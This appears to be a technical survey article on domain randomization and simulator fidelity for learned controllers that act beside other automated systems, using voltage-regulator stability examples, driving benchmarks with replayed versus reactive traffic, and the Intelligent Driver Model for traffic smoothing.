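# Domain randomization and simulator fidelity when a learned controller works beside other automated systems

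## Training a controller in simulation when other controllers act on the same system

Domain randomization is a method for training a controller in simulation so that it still works on real equipment. The controller trains on many versions of the simulator, each with its own random masses, friction, delays or lighting, in the hope that the real system falls somewhere among them. The method was developed in robotics, mostly on machines that work alone, such as an arm pushing a puck or a hand turning a block. But many controllers act on the same system as other controllers or automated processes, which respond to what they do. A self-driving car shares the road with other automated cars, a program that sets a sending rate shares its network link with other such programs, and a voltage regulator shares a power line with other regulators. A simulator for training such a controller therefore needs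 to model these other controllers and processes as well as the physics.

### Control loops, policies and the reality gap

In a control loop, a sensor measures a system, a controller computes an action from the measurement, an actuator carries out the action, and the sensor measures the result. The plant is the system being controlled, and the policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. A person can write the policy, as with a thermostat. A learned controller uses a policy, usually a neural network, that an algorithm finds through training.

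Controllers are usually trained with reinforcement learning. The policy acts, a reward function scores each step, and the algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions with high total reward become more likely. This takes far more attempts than a real machine can withstand. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (*Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, 2018) generated about two years of simulated experience per hour of computing to train a robot hand to turn a block in its palm.

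A drawback of training in simulation is that the simulator doesn't match the real system exactly. In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026) distinguish the reality gap from the performance gap. The reality gap is how much the simulator's next state and sensor readings differ from the real system's, given the same state and action. The performance gap is the difference between a policy's score in simulation and its score in reality. The performance gap matters more in practice, and it doesn't depend only on the reality gap. A robust policy can do well in reality after training in a crude simulator, while a policy that exploits a quirk of the physics engine can fail even after training in a fairly accurate one.

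In the 2026 lecture *Sim2Real Robot Learning*, Shi sorts simulator errors into two types. In a parametric mismatch, the simulator has the right equation but a wrong number, such as the wrong mass. In a non-parametric mismatch, the simulator omits an effect, such as the aerodynamics of a gust. The same distinction applies to the other controllers, since a simulator can include the right kind of controller with the wrong settings, or the wrong kind of controller.

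### Three standard responses

Domain randomization varies the simulator's parameters during training because the simulator is assumed to be inaccurate. At the start of each training episode, the software draws a set of parameters and usually holds them fixed until the episode ends. The reward then favors policies that do well on average over all the draws. Shi compares this to robust control, an older branch of engineering that designs one controller for a range of systems. The resulting policy may be conservative, performing less well in ordinary conditions in order to remain safe in unusual ones.

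System identification instead tries to make the simulator accurate by estimating a model of the system from its recorded inputs and outputs. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) sent the same series of commands to a real hand and a simulated one, then tuned the simulator until the two sets of joint positions matched as closely as possible. They first had to add simulated tendons, because no parameter values in the old model would have made the finger joints bend in the right order. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually calibrate the simulator first and then apply domain randomization around the calibrated values.

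Residual learning keeps an existing controller or model and learns only a correction to it. *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control* (Johannink, Bahl and colleagues, 2018) adds a learned policy's output to that of a hand-designed controller to set the robot's action. The robot had to insert a block between two standing blocks without tipping them over. With the standing blocks straight, the hand-designed controller and the combined controller each succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts. With the blocks misaligned, the hand-designed controller succeeded in 2 of 20 and the combined controller in 15 of 20, after less than three hours of training on the real robot. More recent work, which *Res-HIL* (2026) summarizes, adds such corrections to policies that imitate human demonstrations. A residual can also correct a simulator, by learning the difference between its predictions and real measurements.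 A residual policy already puts two controllers on one machine, but the engineer owns both and the existing one never changes.

A fourth term, online adaptation, means changing a controller's behavior during operation based on recent observations. Randomization often produces it with little extra work if the policy has a memory. After five seconds of simulated contact between their network and a block, Andrychowicz and colleagues could tell from the network's memory alone, in 80% of cases, whether the block was larger or smaller than average. The network had picked up the block's size without being trained to report it, because size affected how best to move.

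### A short history of domain randomization

Randomized simulators are older than deep learning. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues) traces their roots to the Monte Carlo method of 1949, which computes a result from many random samples. In 1995, Jakobi and colleagues added random noise to sensors and actuators during learning and arguably achieved the first transfer from simulation to a real robot. Koos and colleagues introduced the phrase "reality gap" in 2010.

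Domain randomization in its current form dates from 2017 and was first applied to images. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector on rendered scenes with random lights, camera positions and deliberately unrealistic textures. The detector located objects in real photographs to within about 1.5 centimeters. Each simulated table also held up to ten distractor objects, which varied in shape and position but were otherwise passive.

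In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) randomized the simulator's physics rather than its appearance. They trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target while varying 95 parameters, including the masses of the arm's links, the friction of the puck and the time between actions. On the real arm, a policy with memory succeeded in 89% of 28 trials. A memoryless policy trained with the same randomization succeeded in 67% of 12 trials, and a memoryless policy trained without randomization failed all ten. The trials were few, but the differences were large. Randomizing the timing mattered a great deal. When they fixed the time between actions and randomized everything else, success fell to 29%.

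A robot hand made domain randomization famous. Andrychowicz and colleagues got a median of 13 consecutive block rotations on the real hand when they trained with all randomizations, compared with zero when they trained without any. The randomized policy needed about 100 years of simulated experience to reach the performance that took about three years in a simulator without randomization. A year later, Akkaya and colleagues automated the choice of randomization ranges so that the distribution of simulators became harder during training, and the hand solved a Rubik's cube.

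In a recent survey, Aljalbout and colleagues count domain randomization among the most widely used ways to overcome the reality gap, and list walking robots and champion-level drone racing among its results. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, a survey of 232 works up to November 2026, describe how simulators that run on graphics processors shorten training. One group trained a four-legged robot to walk on flat ground in under four minutes. They also report that in 2018 a team working on a four-legged robot found that randomizing the dynamics was insufficient, and had to improve the model of the motors first and randomize only what remained uncertain. Methods exist for fitting the randomization ranges to real data, but He and Xu judge that the ranges are still "largely empirical". *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents that use software tools, with noisy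 text in place of sensor noise and failing service calls in place of faulty motors.

### The neighbor as a separate term

Write x for the state of the system now and x' for its state one step later. Then

x' = f(x, u, w; ξ)

w = g(history; φ)

Here u is the learner's action and w is the neighbor's. The function f describes the physics, and ξ contains the physical parameters, such as masses, friction or line resistance. The neighbor chooses w by applying its own rule g to its past observations, and φ contains the settings of that rule, such as gains, thresholds, delays or neural network weights. The neighbor model is the simulator's approximation of g and φ.

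Muratore and colleagues write the goal of domain randomization as maximizing the average of J(θ, ξ) over random draws of ξ, where θ is the policy's weights and J is the total reward it collects. This expression does not include φ. Mathematically, φ could be counted as part of ξ, but the usual practice is to vary ξ and leave g and φ fixed. The 2017 pushing experiment is a partial exception, because Peng and colleagues also randomized the gains of the arm's built-in position controller, from half to twice their default values. They therefore varied the settings of a second controller, though one inside the robot.

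The surveys also give little attention to other controllers. Aljalbout and colleagues list many sources of the reality gap, including batteries, contact, lens distortion and lost messages. Their most relevant entries cover simulated humans, who typically follow preset motions with basic reactions, and the robot's own low-level control and safety mechanisms. He and Xu exclude autonomous driving and discuss multi-robot systems only in selected cases.

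Substituting the second equation into the first gives the effective plant, the combination of the physical system and the neighbors' reactions that the learner acts on in practice. A simulator can have f exactly right and still get the effective plant wrong, because the neighbor's reaction to u also affects the system through w. An experiment with robotic fish shows how much g can matter by itself. *Robots that learn to evaluate models of collective behavior* (2026) trained a policy on each of four models of how fish respond to a robot, then ran the policies in the other models. Behavior diverged far more across models than within one. The models differed in interaction fidelity, which is how closely simulated neighbors' reactions match those of real neighbors.

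In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots* (2026), all the simulated robots finished their actions in the same step, but the real robots took different amounts of time. With the real robots, the same starting state and commands could therefore lead to different next states.

A small example shows how this can go wrong even when every part works. Two regulators correct the same voltage error x. The learner pushes back with u = −kx and the neighbor with w = −φx. The equipment has strength ξ, nominally 1, so

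x' = x + ξ(u + w) = [1 − ξ(k + φ)] x

The factor in brackets is the pole. It multiplies the error at every step, so the error dies out if the pole's size is below 1. Suppose the simulator has no neighbor (φ = 0) and draws ξ between 0.7 and 1.3. A learner with k = 1 does well, since the pole stays between 0.3 and −0.3 in every draw. Suppose it is then installed beside a neighbor with φ = 0.9, which is also a good regulator on its own. At ξ = 1 the pole is −0.9, so the error flips sign each step and shrinks by only a tenth. At ξ = 1.3, the top of the training range, the pole is −1.47 and the error grows. The stability margin is how much the loop can change before errors stop dying out. The learner could tolerate any strength ξ below 2 when it was alone, but the limit beside the neighbor is about 1.05.

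### Three settings and six kinds of neighbor model

In traffic, g is a driving rule. *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, 2000) describes the most common simple one, the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for a car's acceleration based on its speed, the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. In the IDM, φ includes the driver's desired speed and preferred time gap. On a network link, g is another sender's rule for speeding up or slowing down in response to delays and lost packets, and φ sets how sharply it does so. In power equipment, g is the feedback law of another regulator or inverter (a device that feeds solar or battery power into the grid), and φ includes its gain and delay.

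A simulator can represent g in six ways:

- A constant or replayed neighbor holds one action or repeats recorded motion whatever the learner does, which is called log replay. It can show whether the learner copes with realistic movement around it, and cannot show any response to the learner.
- A fixed rule, such as IDM or a network fitted to recordings, can make the neighbor a reactive agent, one whose actions depend on what the learner does. It shows a single style of reaction and is silent on every other.
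- A copy of the learner shows what happens when everyone runs the same policy, but not how that policy fares beside a stranger.
- A rule with random parameters draws φ afresh for each episode. It shows whether the learner tolerates gentler, sharper or slower versions of a known rule, and cannot show a neighbor with a different form of rule.
- A population of learned policies, or partner population, supplies many different neighbors during training. It can prepare the learner for zero-shot coordination, which means working with a partner never met in training and without further learning, but cannot show partners unlike any in the population.
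- A neighbor that itself keeps learning can show how two controllers reshape each other over time, and cannot show how the learner would do against any one settled neighbor.

How the other controllers are simulated often depends on what is convenient for training. *DriveMLP* (2026), a study of learned driving, replays recorded traffic because its reward compares the learner with the recorded human driver at every step. If the surrounding cars reacted to the learner, the recorded path would no longer be sensible to copy. *TerraZero* (2026) trains by self-play, with copies of the learner as traffic. It avoids models fitted to recordings because, according to the paper, most of them react to the learner weakly or not at all, and the reactions get worse over long simulations.

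The choice of how to model other vehicles can also change test results. In *AETHER* (2026), a testbed for driving software, researchers replaced the reactive traffic with a few cars that followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). About half of the test episodes changed outcome, and the scores went up. The swap also changed the number of cars, so the new driving rule may account for only part of the effect.

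## Neighbors that are fixed or replayed from recordings

When a simulated neighbor is fixed or replayed from a recording, w is the same whatever the learner does. The simulator includes the learner's direct effect on the system but omits its effect through the neighbor.

### What the missing feedback does to stability

The two voltage regulators from the previous section show how much this can matter. Set the strength of the equipment to 1, so that

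x' = x + u + w, with u = −kx

Here x is the voltage error and k is the learner's gain, which sets how hard it pushes back against an error of a given size. If w is constant, the system settles at x = w/k. Measuring the error from that steady state removes w from the equation:

x' = (1 − k)x

With a gain of k, the pole is 1 − k. Training in this simulator favors k = 1, which removes an error in a single step. This gain also seems to leave a wide stability margin, because it could double to 2 before errors stopped dying out.

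Suppose the real neighbor is a second regulator that applies w = −k_n x, where k_n is its gain (φ in the earlier version of the example). The pole is now 1 − k − k_n. With k = 1 and k_n = 0.8, an error of 1 becomes −0.8, because the two regulators together push back by 1.8 when 1 would be enough. The next step turns −0.8 into 0.64, and the error takes 21 steps to fall below 1% of its original size. With k_n = 1.2 the pole is −1.2, and the error grows at every step.

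| Neighbor's gain k_n | Pole when k = 1 | What happens to an error | Learner gain at which errors stop dying out | Learner gain that removes an error in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed neighbor) | 0 | Gone after 1 step | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.8 | Below 1% after 21 steps | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | −1.2 | Ten times larger after 13 steps | 0.8 | −0.2 |

Each neighbor settles quickly on its own, with a pole of 0.2 for a gain of 0.8 and −0.2 for a gain of 1.2.

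The last column shows that the simulator also trains the learner toward the wrong gain. Beside a neighbor with a gain of 0.8, the best learner has a gain of 0.2, a fifth of the gain that works best in the simulator. Beside a neighbor with a gain of 1.2, the best learner pushes slightly in the wrong direction to offset the neighbor's overcorrection. Longer training or more accurate simulated physics wouldn't help. Testing in the same simulator wouldn't reveal the problem, because the policy with k = 1 gets a perfect score there.

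### How log replay works

In driving research, the fixed neighbor is usually a recording. Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues (2024), in *Towards learning-based planning*, describe nuPlan, a benchmark they built from 1,282 hours of human driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. A test with log replay goes as follows:

1. The simulator picks a moment in a recording and puts every road user where it was at that moment. The learner's car takes the place of the car that made the recording.
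2. The learner observes the scene and plans a path.
3. A tracking controller and a simple model of vehicle motion move the learner's car along the path for one time step.
4. Every other road user moves to the position it had in the recording at that time.
5. The learner observes the new scene, and the cycle continues until the recording ends.

The clock alone determines where the other cars are. The regulator example gives the size of the resulting error. Let d be the difference between the simulated voltage error and the recorded one, and let ū be the action that the original controller took during the recording. Subtracting the recorded step from the simulated step gives

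under replay: d' = d + (u − ū)

in reality: d' = d + (u − ū) − k_n d

If the learner does exactly what the original controller did, d stays at zero and the replay is perfect. Once the learner departs from the recording, the replay is wrong by k_n d at every step, so the error depends on how far the learner has departed and how strongly the neighbor reacts. Similarly, Karnchanachari and colleagues call replay of traffic a near-perfect recreation of the recorded data, but warn that the simulation quickly diverges when the learner acts differently from the recorded driver.

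The most common result is a rear-end collision. Suppose that in the recording, one car followed another at a distance of 12 meters, both moving at 10 meters per second. The learner replaces the front car and drives at 8 meters per second. A real driver behind it would slow down, but the replayed car keeps its recorded speed, closes the gap by 2 meters every second, and hits the learner after six seconds.

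nuPlan also offers reactive cars that follow the IDM, the car-following formula described earlier. Karnchanachari and colleagues found that these reduce false collisions and let scenarios run longer. Even in this mode, pedestrians and cyclists still replay their recordings, because the team considered their behavior too hard to model. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) also reports many collisions under replay when the tested car departs from its recording.

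### How many collisions come from the replay

Researchers at Tongji University measured the size of this effect in *AETHER*. They ran four existing planners, programs that choose a car's path, on 55 recorded scenes. Each scene had three starting conditions, one as recorded and two with small changes in position, heading and speed. They ran each combination once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic, for at most 12 seconds each time. After a few technical failures, 656 pairs of episodes remained.

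In the reactive version, each recorded car keeps to its recorded path and speed until something blocks it. It then brakes according to the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and catches up with its recorded schedule once the way is clear. A collision counts as the planner's fault unless the planner's car was standing still or a faster vehicle hit it from behind.

Collisions that were not the planner's fault fell from 195 under replay to 9 with reactive traffic. Of the replay collisions, 98% were rear-end collisions. Sudden braking explains few of them, since the planner's car had braked hard in the preceding two seconds in only 6% of cases. Instead, most of the planners' cars were not where the recorded car had been. In one example, a replayed car hit the planner's slower car from behind after 5.75 seconds. With reactive traffic, the same car braked and the episode ran to its time limit.

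Collisions that were the planner's fault went from 113 to 139. According to the paper's abstract, replay "inflates collision rates while under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself" (the ego is the car under test). The evidence is strong for the inflated collision rates but weaker for the under-counting. The increase is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to +10, so the data are compatible with no change. The number rose for each of the four planners, which hints at a real effect, but all four drove the same scenes and each planner's own interval includes zero. The body of the paper, unlike the abstract, describes the change as not significant.

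Under-counting is still plausible because a collision ends the episode, so a false rear-end collision after five seconds can hide a mistake the planner would have made after eight. But the increase may have other causes. The reactive version adds cars when fewer than five moving vehicles are near the planner, so some of the extra collisions may involve cars that weren't in the replay. Also, 36% of the at-fault collisions in reactive traffic happened after the car had moved or turned too far from the recording for the researchers to trust the simulated camera images. Flawed images, rather than the planner, may have caused some of those collisions.

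The count of 9 with reactive cars is also uncertain, because the researchers did not check those cars against real driving, and real drivers sometimes hit slow cars. The true number of rear-end collisions is probably well below 195, but this experiment can't show that it is as low as 9.

Replay distorted the planners' ranking much less than it distorted the collisions. The four planners came out in the same order in both versions, although the experiment couldn't reliably separate planners with adjacent ranks. The fault rule helps preserve the ranking because it doesn't count most of the collisions that replay creates against the planner. But under the same rule, a planner loses little for driving in a way that would get it hit from behind on a real road.

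### Training against a recording

A learner trained against replayed neighbors can adapt to the peculiarities of the recording. Yadav and Meisen (2026) point out in *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* that a learner can wait for a gap in traffic that the recording guarantees, and never learn to negotiate for one.

The learner trained with replayed cars, reactive cars, or an even mix of the two. A neural network controlled the reactive cars by predicting how each would move, given its destination and the learner's position. When the learner replanned once a second, it collided in 2.24% of tests after training with replayed cars, 2.10% with reactive cars and 2.00% with the mix. When it replanned twice a second, the rates were 3.08% with replayed cars, 3.35% with reactive cars and 3.10% with the mix. At each replanning rate, the differences between the kinds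 of traffic are about as large as the variation between training runs, or smaller.

The timing of the collisions varied more. Reactive training cut collisions in the first second by more than 23%, while replay training did better between the fourth and sixth seconds. Yadav and Meisen suspect that their simulated cars drift or become passive over several seconds, whereas recorded cars keep driving like people. A reactive neighbor model can therefore introduce its own errors, and mixing in some recorded cars limits them. However, all of their tests used replayed traffic, so the results can't show which training works best among cars that react.

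*SimScale* (2025) found a similarly small advantage for reactive traffic in extra training scenes generated for a planner. Reactive scenes raised the score from 43.7 to 44.4 with one image network and from 45.6 to 46.7 with another, even though there were fewer of them.

### Why DriveMLP trains on replay

*DriveMLP* makes the best case for training against replayed traffic. With the settings used in the experiments, its reward for staying close to the recorded human driver is

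r = 0.7 exp(−δ / 3s) + 0.3 exp(−|v − v_h| / 4)

where δ is the distance between the learner and the human's recorded position, s is how far the human moved in that step, v is the learner's speed and v_h is the human's speed. If the human moved 1 meter and the learner is 3 meters away, the first exponential is about 0.37. Dividing by s allows larger errors at higher speeds.

Replayed traffic never changes, so the human driver's path remains a fixed reference for this reward. The learner gets feedback at every step, and nobody has to write rules for good driving or train a second network to judge it.

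The method also limits how far the learner can stray. An episode ends with a penalty if the learner leaves the road, touches another road user, or drives more than twice as fast as the human. In the regulator example, this corresponds to keeping d small, which keeps the replay error k_n d small. Removing the speed condition lowered the score in reactive traffic from 86.51 to 84.11, and removing the collision condition lowered it to 79.14. The speed condition doesn't apply to a learner that drives too slowly. A replayed car can still run into a slow learner from behind, and the resulting penalty discourages the learner from driving more cautiously than the human did.

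The researchers tested the policy on three sets of nuPlan scenarios. Flow Planner and PLUTO are earlier planners that learned by imitating recorded drivers. The last row shows DriveMLP's network trained by behavior cloning, which teaches it to copy the human's action in each recorded situation without ever letting it drive.

| Planner | Val14, replay | Val14, reactive | Test14-Hard, replay | Test14-Hard, reactive | Test14, replay | Test14, reactive |
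|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveMLP | 90.38 | 86.51 | 76.68 | 74.50 | 86.38 | 87.06 |
| Flow Planner | 90.43 | 83.31 | 76.47 | 70.42 | 89.88 | 82.93 |
| PLUTO | 88.89 | 78.11 | 70.03 | 59.74 | 89.90 | 78.62 |
| Same network, behavior cloning | 53.64 | 32.36 | 17.06 | 19.50 | 30.36 | 33.01 |

DriveMLP trained only with replayed cars, but its advantage appears in reactive traffic. In replayed traffic, it roughly ties with the best earlier planner on two sets and trails it on the third. The researchers suggest that planners trained purely by imitation learn to rely on where other cars usually are when the human takes a certain action, a pattern that no longer holds when the cars react. A policy that has to drive and correct its own drift during training may depend more on its own speed and position. The behavior cloning results support the view that practice at driving matters a great deal,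 even when the surrounding traffic is recorded.

The reactive cars in nuPlan follow the IDM along the center of their lanes, so they react in only one, fairly predictable way. On InterPlan, which adds rare and difficult interactions to nuPlan scenes, DriveMLP's advantage disappears. It scored 37.07 on the official set of 80 scenarios, against 49.27 for PLUTO, which also receives reference paths as an input. On a larger set of 335 scenarios, it scored 58.43, against 61.82 for Flow Planner. The failures the researchers list include missed chances to enter a gap, a maneuver that often depends on how other drivers respond. They haven't tested the policy on a real car.

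The regulator example also shows why success in traffic may not carry over to other systems. A car that brakes behind a slow learner makes the learner's deviation less dangerous, but a second voltage regulator adds its correction to the learner's, which can make the two unstable together even if the learner is well tuned.

### Speed and repeatability

Replay is also popular because tests need little computation and are easy to repeat. *NAVSIM* (2024) took this idea furthest. The planner receives real camera images from one moment and outputs a path for the next four seconds. The simulator then moves the planner's car along that path while the other road users follow their recordings. Because the planner receives no new images during those four seconds, the simulator doesn't have to produce images of places where the recording car never went. A deterministic planner gets the same score every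 time the test is repeated. A 2024 NAVSIM competition drew 463 entries from 143 teams.

*NAVSIM* tested whether this shortcut still gives useful scores by running 151 planners both in its own benchmark and in longer nuPlan simulations, where the planner kept observing and replanning. The NAVSIM score tracked the nuPlan score better than the older measure, distance from the human's path, did. Replacing replayed cars with IDM cars in the nuPlan simulations barely changed the correlation. This agrees with the stable ranking in *AETHER*. Replay can be good enough for ranking planners and still be misleading about why a particular planner crashed. *NAVSIM* cautions that a high score doesn't guarantee good driving in a full simulation, and recommends using reactive simulators as well.

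Most of the computing time saved comes from not generating new images, rather than from ignoring how other road users react. In AETHER, one simulation step with six cameras took about two seconds. Moving all the road users and checking for collisions took 0.08 seconds of that, while rendering the images, repairing them and running the planner took nearly all the rest. Simple reactive cars therefore add little computing time once a simulator is already producing images at every step.

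Repeatability is a stronger reason to use fixed or replayed neighbors. In repeated runs of AETHER with the same settings, the collision outcome changed in 5 to 6% of episodes. Reactive traffic also makes it harder to compare planners fairly, because each planner changes the traffic around it. Yadav and Meisen therefore chose replay for their tests, arguing that with reactive cars a score would partly measure the quality of the traffic model.

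Researchers were still using replay widely in 2026. *DriveE2E* (2025) combines replayed road users with newly rendered images at each step, and lists the road users' inability to react as its main limitation. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a planner that approaches the human score on the first version of NAVSIM. *BLUE* (2026) also uses the benchmark, but says it doesn't cover long interactions or errors that build up over time. A planner can therefore approach the human score without being tested on how it affects other drivers. *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) follows the advice to use a second test by pairing NAVSIM's newer version with a simulator in which the planner keeps driving.

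### When a fixed neighbor is good enough

The regulator example suggests three situations in which a fixed neighbor is a reasonable approximation.

**The neighbor reacts weakly.** The pole is at 1 − k with a fixed neighbor and at 1 − k − k_n with the real one. If k = 1 and k_n = 0.05, the pole moves from 0 to −0.05, and an error still falls below 1% of its initial size within two steps. The learner's stability margin determines how weak the reaction must be for the simulator to ignore it. A more aggressive learner with k = 1.9 has a pole of −0.9 in the simulator, where an error takes 44 steps to fall below 1%. A reaction of 0.05 moves the pole to −0.95 and increases the time to 90 steps, and a reaction of 0.15 would make the system unstable. Weak reactions also add up. Twenty neighbors with a gain of 0.05 each act like one neighbor with a gain of 1. Beside them, even the learner with k =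 1 has a pole of −1, so its errors never die out.

**The influence runs one way.** Some neighbors affect the learner but don't respond to it, such as a traffic light on a fixed timer or a factory machine that draws power on a schedule. The neighbor's action w is then independent of x, so a recording of it is exactly right. Traffic comes close to this for the cars ahead of the learner, because drivers pay more attention to the car in front than to the car behind. Replay is therefore usually safer for those cars than for the ones following the learner, and the rear-end collisions in AETHER fit this pattern. If the neighbor instead responds to the learner but can't affect it, the learner's pole is still correct, but the simulator won't show any trouble that the learner causes for the neighbor.

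**The neighbor is much slower than the learner.** Suppose the neighbor measures the voltage and updates its action only once every 100 steps. Between updates w is constant, so a simulator with a fixed neighbor predicts the learner's behavior correctly. NAVSIM similarly assumes that other road users won't respond to the planner within four seconds, although a driver can brake well within that time.

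A slow neighbor can still cause instability over a longer period. With k = 1, the learner settles at x = w soon after each update. At the next update, the neighbor measures this leftover error and sets its new action to −k_n w. If k_n = 0.8, the error shrinks by a fifth at each update. If k_n = 1.2, it grows by a fifth and is more than ten times larger after 13 updates, or 1,300 steps. A simulator whose episodes last 100 steps would never show this growth. Checking the slow interaction between the two controllers requires a separate test, with a neighbor that reacts and a run that covers many of its updates.

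## Neighbors that follow a fixed rule: driver models in mixed traffic

A neighbor that follows a fixed rule reacts to the learner, but always in the same way. In the regulator example, a learner that trains beside a simulated neighbor with a gain of 0.8 settles on k = 0.2 and leaves most of the correcting to the neighbor. If the real neighbor doesn't respond at all, the pole is 0.8 and an error takes 21 steps to fall below 1% of its original size. If the real neighbor also has a gain of 0.8 but acts on the previous step's measurement, the error oscillates and takes about 40 steps to fade. A simulator with reactive neighbors can still be wrong about how strongly or quickly they react.

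Traffic researchers have the longest experience with neighbors that follow fixed rules, and in 2022 they ran a large field test of controllers trained among such neighbors.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM of Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing gives a car's acceleration as

dv/dt = a [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s*/s)²]

s* = s₀ + max(0, vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)))

The formula uses three measurements: the car's speed v, the gap s to the car ahead from bumper to bumper, and the closing speed Δv, which is how much faster the car is moving than the one ahead. It also has six parameters:

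| Parameter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v₀ | Speed the driver would choose on an empty road |
| δ | Exponent that sets how acceleration fades as the car approaches v₀ |
| a | Maximum acceleration |
| b | Comfortable braking |
| s₀ | Gap the driver keeps when traffic is standing still |
| T | Time gap the driver wants to the car ahead |

The quantity s* is the desired gap. On an empty road, the last term in the brackets vanishes, and the car accelerates until it reaches v₀. In traffic, that term grows as the actual gap shrinks relative to the desired one.

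A car follows another, both moving at 20 meters per second (m/s), with v₀ = 30 m/s, δ = 4, s₀ = 2 m, T = 1 s and a = 1.3 m/s². The desired gap is 2 + 20 × 1 = 22 m, and the speed term (20/30)⁴ is about 0.20. At a gap of 22 m, the acceleration is 1.3 × (1 − 0.20 − 1), or about −0.26 m/s², so the car drops back a little. At a gap of 40 m, the gap term falls to (22/40)², or about 0.30, and the acceleration is about +0.65 m/s². The car settles at a gap of about 24.6 m, where the acceleration is zero, which is slightly more than the desired gap.

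The closing speed has a large effect on the desired gap. If the car ahead slows to 15 m/s and b is 2 m/s², the desired gap rises from 22 m to 53 m. At an actual gap of 40 m, the following car then brakes at 1.24 m/s² instead of accelerating.

### String stability and stop-and-go waves

A line of cars is string stable if a speed disturbance shrinks as it passes from car to car, and string unstable if the disturbance grows. String stability differs from the stability of a single control loop, which the pole describes. Even if each driver settles smoothly behind a steady car, the line can still amplify small slowdowns.

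When one car slows briefly, the driver behind reacts only once the gap has begun to close. By the time the two speeds match, the gap is too short, so the second driver has to go slower than the first for a while to widen it. The third driver faces a slightly deeper slowdown than the second did. After enough cars, a driver stops completely. The stop travels backward along the road as cars join it from behind and leave it at the front, which is why drivers encounter jams with no visible cause.

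For small disturbances there is an exact condition. Let A_s, A_v and A_l be the changes in a car's acceleration per unit change in its gap, its own speed and the speed of the car ahead. The line is string stable if

A_v² − A_l² ≥ 2A_s

The controllers discussed below trained among IDM cars with v₀ = 35 m/s, T = 1.24 s, a = 1.3 m/s², b = 2 m/s², δ = 4 and s₀ = 2 m. At 10 m/s, these settings give 0.30 on the left and 0.36 on the right, so the line of cars is unstable. An oscillation that repeats every 40 seconds grows by about 1% from one car to the next. It is about a quarter larger after 24 cars and almost seven times larger after 200, as long as it stays small enough for the calculation to hold.

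Real drivers produce the same effect. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 22 cars started evenly spaced on a 260-meter ring road. Stop-and-go waves soon appeared, although the road had no bottleneck. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) found that waves could sustain themselves on a simulated 314-meter ring once it held 27 cars.

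In simulation, identical IDM cars with identical gaps and speeds would stay in formation forever, even where the formation is unstable, because there is no disturbance to amplify. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) therefore describes adding a small random amount to each car's acceleration at every time step. This noise starts waves, which then grow because of the string instability.

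### Flow and the scaled city

An automated car can weaken a stop-and-go wave by leaving a larger gap and driving at a steadier speed, so that it keeps moving through the slowdown instead of repeating it. In *Flow*, Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017) built software that connects traffic simulators to reinforcement learning, so that researchers could train such cars among simulated human drivers, a mixture they call mixed autonomy. In every road layout they tried, automating 5 to 10% of the cars raised the average speed by at least 40% over simulated human traffic.

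*Simulation to Scaled City* (Jang, Remer and colleagues, 2018) moved policies from Flow out of the simulator and into a 1:25 scale model city at the University of Delaware. Two cars with learned controllers each led a group of vehicles into a roundabout. The policy learned to hold one group back so that the other could pass. A policy trained without noise often caused severe slowdowns in the model city, while one trained with noise in its observations and actions cut the average travel time by 5% and the longest by 22%.

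Chalaki, Beaver and colleagues (2019), in *Zero-Shot Autonomous Vehicle Policy Transfer*, repeated the test with an adversary, a second policy that earned reward when the first one did badly and could slightly alter its observations and actions. Trips became 6.3% shorter than without learned cars, and there were no crashes. When the adversary could alter only the observations, trips became 9.6% shorter, but there were ten crashes over 26 trials. Plain random noise did much worse than in the earlier experiment, so its benefit depended on details of the setup. With noise in both observations and actions, trips became 9.2% longer, while a policy trained without noise shortened them by 3.5%.

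The other cars in Chalaki and colleagues' model city followed the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), just as they had in training, so the simulator error and noise in these trials did not involve how neighbors drive. The trials tested whether a policy could cope with real motors, delays and positions, but not whether it could cope with neighbors that followed a different rule.

### Training the controllers for Interstate 24

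CIRCLES, a research project on reducing stop-and-go waves, tested the idea in traffic with ordinary drivers. In November 2022 it put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, most of them running a learned controller. The automation controlled only speed, and people steered.

*Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simple single-lane simulator, used because a full simulation of the highway would have been slow to run and hard to calibrate. The car at the front replays speeds that an instrumented car recorded on I-24. One automated car follows it, and 24 cars driven by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) follow the automated one. Lichtlé and colleagues chose IDM parameters that make traffic string unstable below 18 m/s, so that any wave the automated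 car lets through will grow behind it. Each training episode used 50 seconds from one of four recordings with strong waves, and training took about six hours on 90 processors.

This setup replays a log for the leader and uses a fixed rule for the cars behind. The recording is nearly right for the leader because the automated car barely affects it. The cars behind have to react because the controller is meant to change how they drive.

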